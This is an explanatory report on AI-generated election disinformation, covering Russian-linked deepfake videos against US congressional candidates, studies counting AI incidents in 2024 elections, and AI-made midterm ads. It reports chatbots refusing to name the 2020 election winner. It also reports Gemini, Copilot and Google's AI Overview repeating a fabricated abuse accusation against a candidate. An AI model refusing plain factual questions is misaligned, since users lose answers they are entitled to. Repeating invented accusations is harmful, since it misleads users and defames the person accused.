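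This time the evidence for AI was much stronger. The detection tool Hive scored the two videos as 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories also noticed that the lip movements did not match the sound, the body was unusually still and the voice was monotone. Farid, who had doubted that the Walz video was AI-made, thought this one probably was. In 2024 the group had hired a man who looked nothing like Metro. With AI, it could now imitate the appearance of the person whose name it was using, although Lewis called the result "very bad AI".

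Linvill again identified Storm-1516, on stronger evidence than a similar style. The accounts that shared the new material had also shared the group's earlier work, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Another video from the same weeks used a fake newscast and photographs of former staff to attack Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. Farid called the video "fairly low-tech".

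Official confirmation was less direct than in 2024. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond to questions about these two. But Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, told Politico that Russia was running an online campaign against candidates for Congress, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026).

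X acted more firmly than it had over the Walz video. It took down the original post and suspended the account, which was created in September and had Romania as its signup country. More than 850,000 people saw the video in its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. That is far fewer than saw the Walz video. The suspension may have limited its reach, but so may the lack of a single large account to spread it. Copies were still circulating a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

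The chatbots' role was new. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini, Copilot and AI Overview, the summary Google puts above its search results, all repeated the invented accusation, although the pages AI Overview cited did not mention it. An answer that leaves out that the accuser was fake misleads the person asking, even though an accusation did exist in a narrow sense. Google and Microsoft did not reply to NewsGuard.

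The Council on Foreign Relations blames a "data void", a period when people are searching for a new claim but reliable sources have not yet covered it. A chatbot that relies on web searches may then find little except the claim. This would explain why the same kinds of tools did well in NPR's test two months earlier, which used false stories that fact-checkers had already examined. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach chatbots, and nobody has counted how many voters received the false answer.

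Gilbert had found two chatbots, Gemini and Copilot, refusing to name the winner of the 2020 election. A filter as broad as Gemini's in 2024 might well have blocked the question about Talarico too. A refusal, or a warning that little reliable information existed, would have been better than the answer these tools gave about a day-old accusation against a candidate.

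## Did AI change the 2024 results or mainly add volume?

AI mainly added to an already large supply of misleading material. People used it in most of the countries that held national elections in 2024, but researchers have found no conclusive evidence that it changed a result.

A claim that AI "affected" the elections can mean that AI content was common, that it deceived people, that it changed votes or that it changed who won. Most of the research on 2024 consists of lists of known cases, which are enough to show that AI content existed and roughly how widespread it was. Showing that it deceived anyone requires knowing what viewers believed, and showing that it changed votes requires comparing people who saw it with similar people who didn't. Showing that it changed who won also requires evidence that enough votes changed in a close contest.

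### How common was AI content?

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, collected 215 incidents of generative AI use from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. According to IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), four-fifths of the countries had incidents, and 90% of incidents involved making content such as audio messages, images or videos. Candidates and parties were responsible for 25% of incidents and foreign actors for 20%, while nearly half had no known source. The average is only about four incidents per country, although one incident could be a whole campaign.

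Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found AI in a much smaller share of elections. Of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, only 19 had examples of AI-enabled interference, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024). IPIE counted any political use of generative AI, including a party's own campaign material, while the Turing researchers counted only interference. They also published before the British election of July 2024, so they missed the second half of the year.

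The United States had more AI disinformation than the countries the Turing researchers had studied earlier. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes them describing the American volumes as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate".

Fortune (2024) reported in September that fake images regularly circulated online during the American campaign, but that many were too cartoonish to take seriously. Trump and his allies, for instance, shared AI-made memes about the false story that Haitian migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating cats and dogs. People could recognise such a picture as artificial and still believe the story.

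### WIRED's 78 cases

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in the WIRED database that Gilbert's colleague Vittoria Elliott worked on. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sorted the cases by intent and estimated what the deceptive material would have cost to make without AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. These included 19 of the 22 campaigning cases, in which candidates or their supporters apparently wanted to improve their campaign material, not to mislead voters. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read out messages he had typed. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. The group also includes parody and chatbots' wrong answers, so some of the material could still have misled people.

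Four of the remaining 39 cases were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. Excluding these, slightly under half of the cases (35 of 74) were deceptive.

For each deceptive case, the two researchers estimated what it would cost to get a similar result from a photo editor, video editor or voice actor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also found that the database listed one video as AI-generated when it featured a hired actor. WIRED seems to have made a similar mistake with the Walz video.

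One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples is the robocall before the New Hampshire primary, in which a clone of Biden's voice asked people not to vote. The call played a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. Rules against such calls had existed for years, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million. The call could work only if people believed that the president was phoning them personally to tell them to stay at home. Kapoor and Narayanan considered its effect unclear. In principle, someone with a list of the numbers called could compare turnout among the voters who got the call with turnout among similar voters who didn't.

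Their other main example is Trump's post suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. The post included many AI-made images of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, but two of the images showed a real supporter in a real shirt. Anyone could have staged more such pictures by giving out shirts at a rally.

Cheap fakes were also far more common. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, documented misinformation about the 2024 election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. These figures compare numbers of items, not audience sizes, so one widely shared deepfake could have reached more people than several cheap fakes.

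The cost estimates are less convincing when someone wants to make a lot of material. A few hundred dollars is little for one video, but a hundred different videos at $300 each would cost $30,000, and AI could make them for much less. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that production was never the main difficulty. A propagandist still has to get people to see the material, and generative AI doesn't make that cheaper.

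Sorting cases by intent also hides some differences. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines data from two tracking projects and identifies seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. It considers whether the communicator is authentic separately from whether the content is correct. By that test, the Venezuelan presenters were inauthentic even though they delivered real news, and a politician who posts a false AI image under his own name is an authentic communicator.

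### What the counts miss

These lists include only cases that somebody noticed. IPIE (2025) drew on media reports from around the world. Rest of World's tracker relied on examples that people flagged to its staff, as GIJN explained when the tracker launched. The tracker in the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images* starts on 1 September 2023, about a month before the Slovak election, and Kapoor and Narayanan counted 133 entries in it.

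A few months before the American presidential election, Brookings' database and three others each had fewer than 100 examples of AI content, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. A team at Purdue University also included posts by ordinary users and still found just under 500, going back to 2017. Brookings did not think even that collection was close to representative.

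AI content in private messages is especially hard to count. The Brennan Center points out that encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, where a growing number of people get news, limit outside oversight. A fake voice message could pass through thousands of family groups without a journalist hearing it. DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative*, a German study of six countries, found when it tried to collect incidents that campaigns also have little reason to reveal that they used AI. The most convincing fakes are probably the most likely to be missing from the counts, because nobody identified them as fakes.

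The true number of cases is certainly higher than the lists suggest, but the share that did harm could be lower. IPIE's researchers classed 69% of incidents as harmful based on how reports portrayed them. Journalists have more reason to write about a faked confession than about a candidate who used AI to translate a speech, so harmless uses probably went unrecorded more often.

### Did AI content change votes?

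Samuel Stockwell, who led the Turing Institute's research, told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the research had found no conclusive evidence that AI meaningfully affected any of the 2024 election results (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). One reason was that AI produced only a small part of the misleading material, compared with false statements by politicians and influencers. Another was that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the fakes hardened existing divisions without winning over undecided voters.

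Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about demand. People look for information that fits their views and are less sceptical when they find it, so even a crude fake can convince supporters, while a polished one will rarely persuade opponents. The two researchers think this applies best to polarised countries with close races, where both main parties can already reach voters. *Don't Panic Yet*, another Knight Institute paper, adds that social, economic and personal circumstances influence how people vote more than AI content does.

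Some of the best-known fakes were also exposed quickly. In Taiwan's January 2024 election, deepfake videos promoted a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft called the China-based operation behind them its first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) reports that fakes in Taiwan and New Hampshire were soon debunked, and concludes that AI campaigns had been less common and less effective than people expected.

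These are good reasons to doubt that AI had a large effect, but they don't rule out a small one. If a fake changed a few thousand votes, nobody could easily separate its effect from everything else in the campaign. Material that reaches only a candidate's supporters might also make them more likely to vote or give money.

AI may also have influenced votes without deceiving anyone. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won the Indonesian presidency after campaigning with AI-generated cartoons that made him look likeable. Voters could know the cartoons were artificial and still warm to him. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such cartoons would have cost very little to make without AI.

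### How many votes would a fake need to change?

Suppose N voters in a state see a fake, and a share s of them switch from the candidate it attacks to the opponent. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. If the opponent wins by M votes, the fake changed the result only if 2sN is greater than M.

In an imaginary state with a margin of 30,000 votes, a fake would have to make more than 15,000 people switch candidates to change the result. That is over 15% of the voters who saw it if 100,000 did, or a little over 1.5% if a million did. A fake that persuaded people to stay at home, as the New Hampshire robocall tried to do, would have to work on more than 30,000 people, because each would reduce the margin by only one vote.

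A post's view count can't be used for N because the same person may view it several times, and viewers include people in other states or countries, people who don't vote, and people who would never have supported the candidate. The most popular post of the Walz video had about 5.4 million views. If, generously, 2% of those views came from the imaginary state, each from a different voter, the post reached 108,000 voters there. If half of them already opposed Walz's party, only 54,000 could have switched their votes, and about 28% of those would have had to switch to change the result.

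In a local race with a margin of 200 votes, only 101 voters would have to switch candidates to change the winner. Stockwell also considers smaller contests more vulnerable because voters may have less fixed opinions of the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

### The case for concern

The 2024 findings describe the tools and habits of one year. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, argues that they don't justify less vigilance and points to the volume and pervasiveness of synthetic content. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research centre, later found attempts to reduce turnout in 2025 elections, along with more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. Cheaper production lets more kinds of people make realistic fakes. In 2024, according to Stockwell, these included politicians, influencers and ordinary voters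 as well as foreign states.

Some harms from AI content have little to do with who wins. During the 2024 British campaign, people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said it had distressed them. Stockwell warned that more such cases could discourage women from standing. That would affect elections before anyone voted, and a study of results would not detect it.

AI also gives people a reason to doubt what is real. In the same campaign, a candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, and a false rumour spread that the candidate did not exist. The candidate received online abuse, although no deepfake was involved. Stockwell blames part of this on exaggerated warnings about AI, which suggests that alarm over fakes can cause some of the harm people fear from the fakes.

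In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily ranked the liar's dividend above deception as a danger. Lists of AI-made content don't capture this harm, because it comes from false denials of authentic material. Measuring it would require finding out whether people believed the denials, and whether they would have believed them before deepfakes became familiar.

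### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

In 2024, American campaigns were wary of using generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and public. Tuquero (2026) reported in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that many had changed their minds by the 2026 midterms. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had made the practice seem normal.

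The conservative group Citizens for Sanity, for example, published ads in June that showed a lifelike Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children. In another, he rolled out a welcome mat at the border. The real Talarico had said that the border should have a welcome mat and a lock on the door, but the ad left out the lock. The group's AI ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, which is the number of times they were shown, not the number of people who saw them. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, so the ban didn't cover the June ads.

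The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, looked for AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and checking visuals itself. By May it had found 33 ads with about $20 million in spending. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million in spending, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gave the project's October count as 220. The project considers its totals underestimates because it is often impossible to tell whether an ad used AI.

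Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total after the election was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. That ratio implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on such ads in 2024, which is so little that the earlier count probably missed some. The exact ratio is therefore only a rough guide, but the increase was clearly enormous.

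AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports $463 million in spending for the two parties' Senate candidates in the two weeks from 28 September to 11 October, more than three times what the project had found for AI ads in the whole campaign up to then. The AI figures measure the cost of showing the ads, not of making them. Even with cheap production, campaigns had to spend heavily to reach an audience, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution.

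Heavy spending on the ads doesn't show that they worked, and they may have backfired. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested voters' reactions by adding AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted them less and were less receptive to their message, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). FiftyPlusOne suggests that some AI videos are meant to spread among influencers who already like the candidate, which could bring in donations and followers without winning over voters.

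But most of the AI ads had no disclaimer. In Wesleyan's September count, unlabelled ads made up 69% of the AI ads and 78% of the spending on them. In October, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the unlabelled share of AI campaign videos at more than 70%. The foundation's result applies directly to only a minority of the advertising. Viewers of the other ads had to notice the AI themselves, and those who didn't had no particular reason to become more suspicious.
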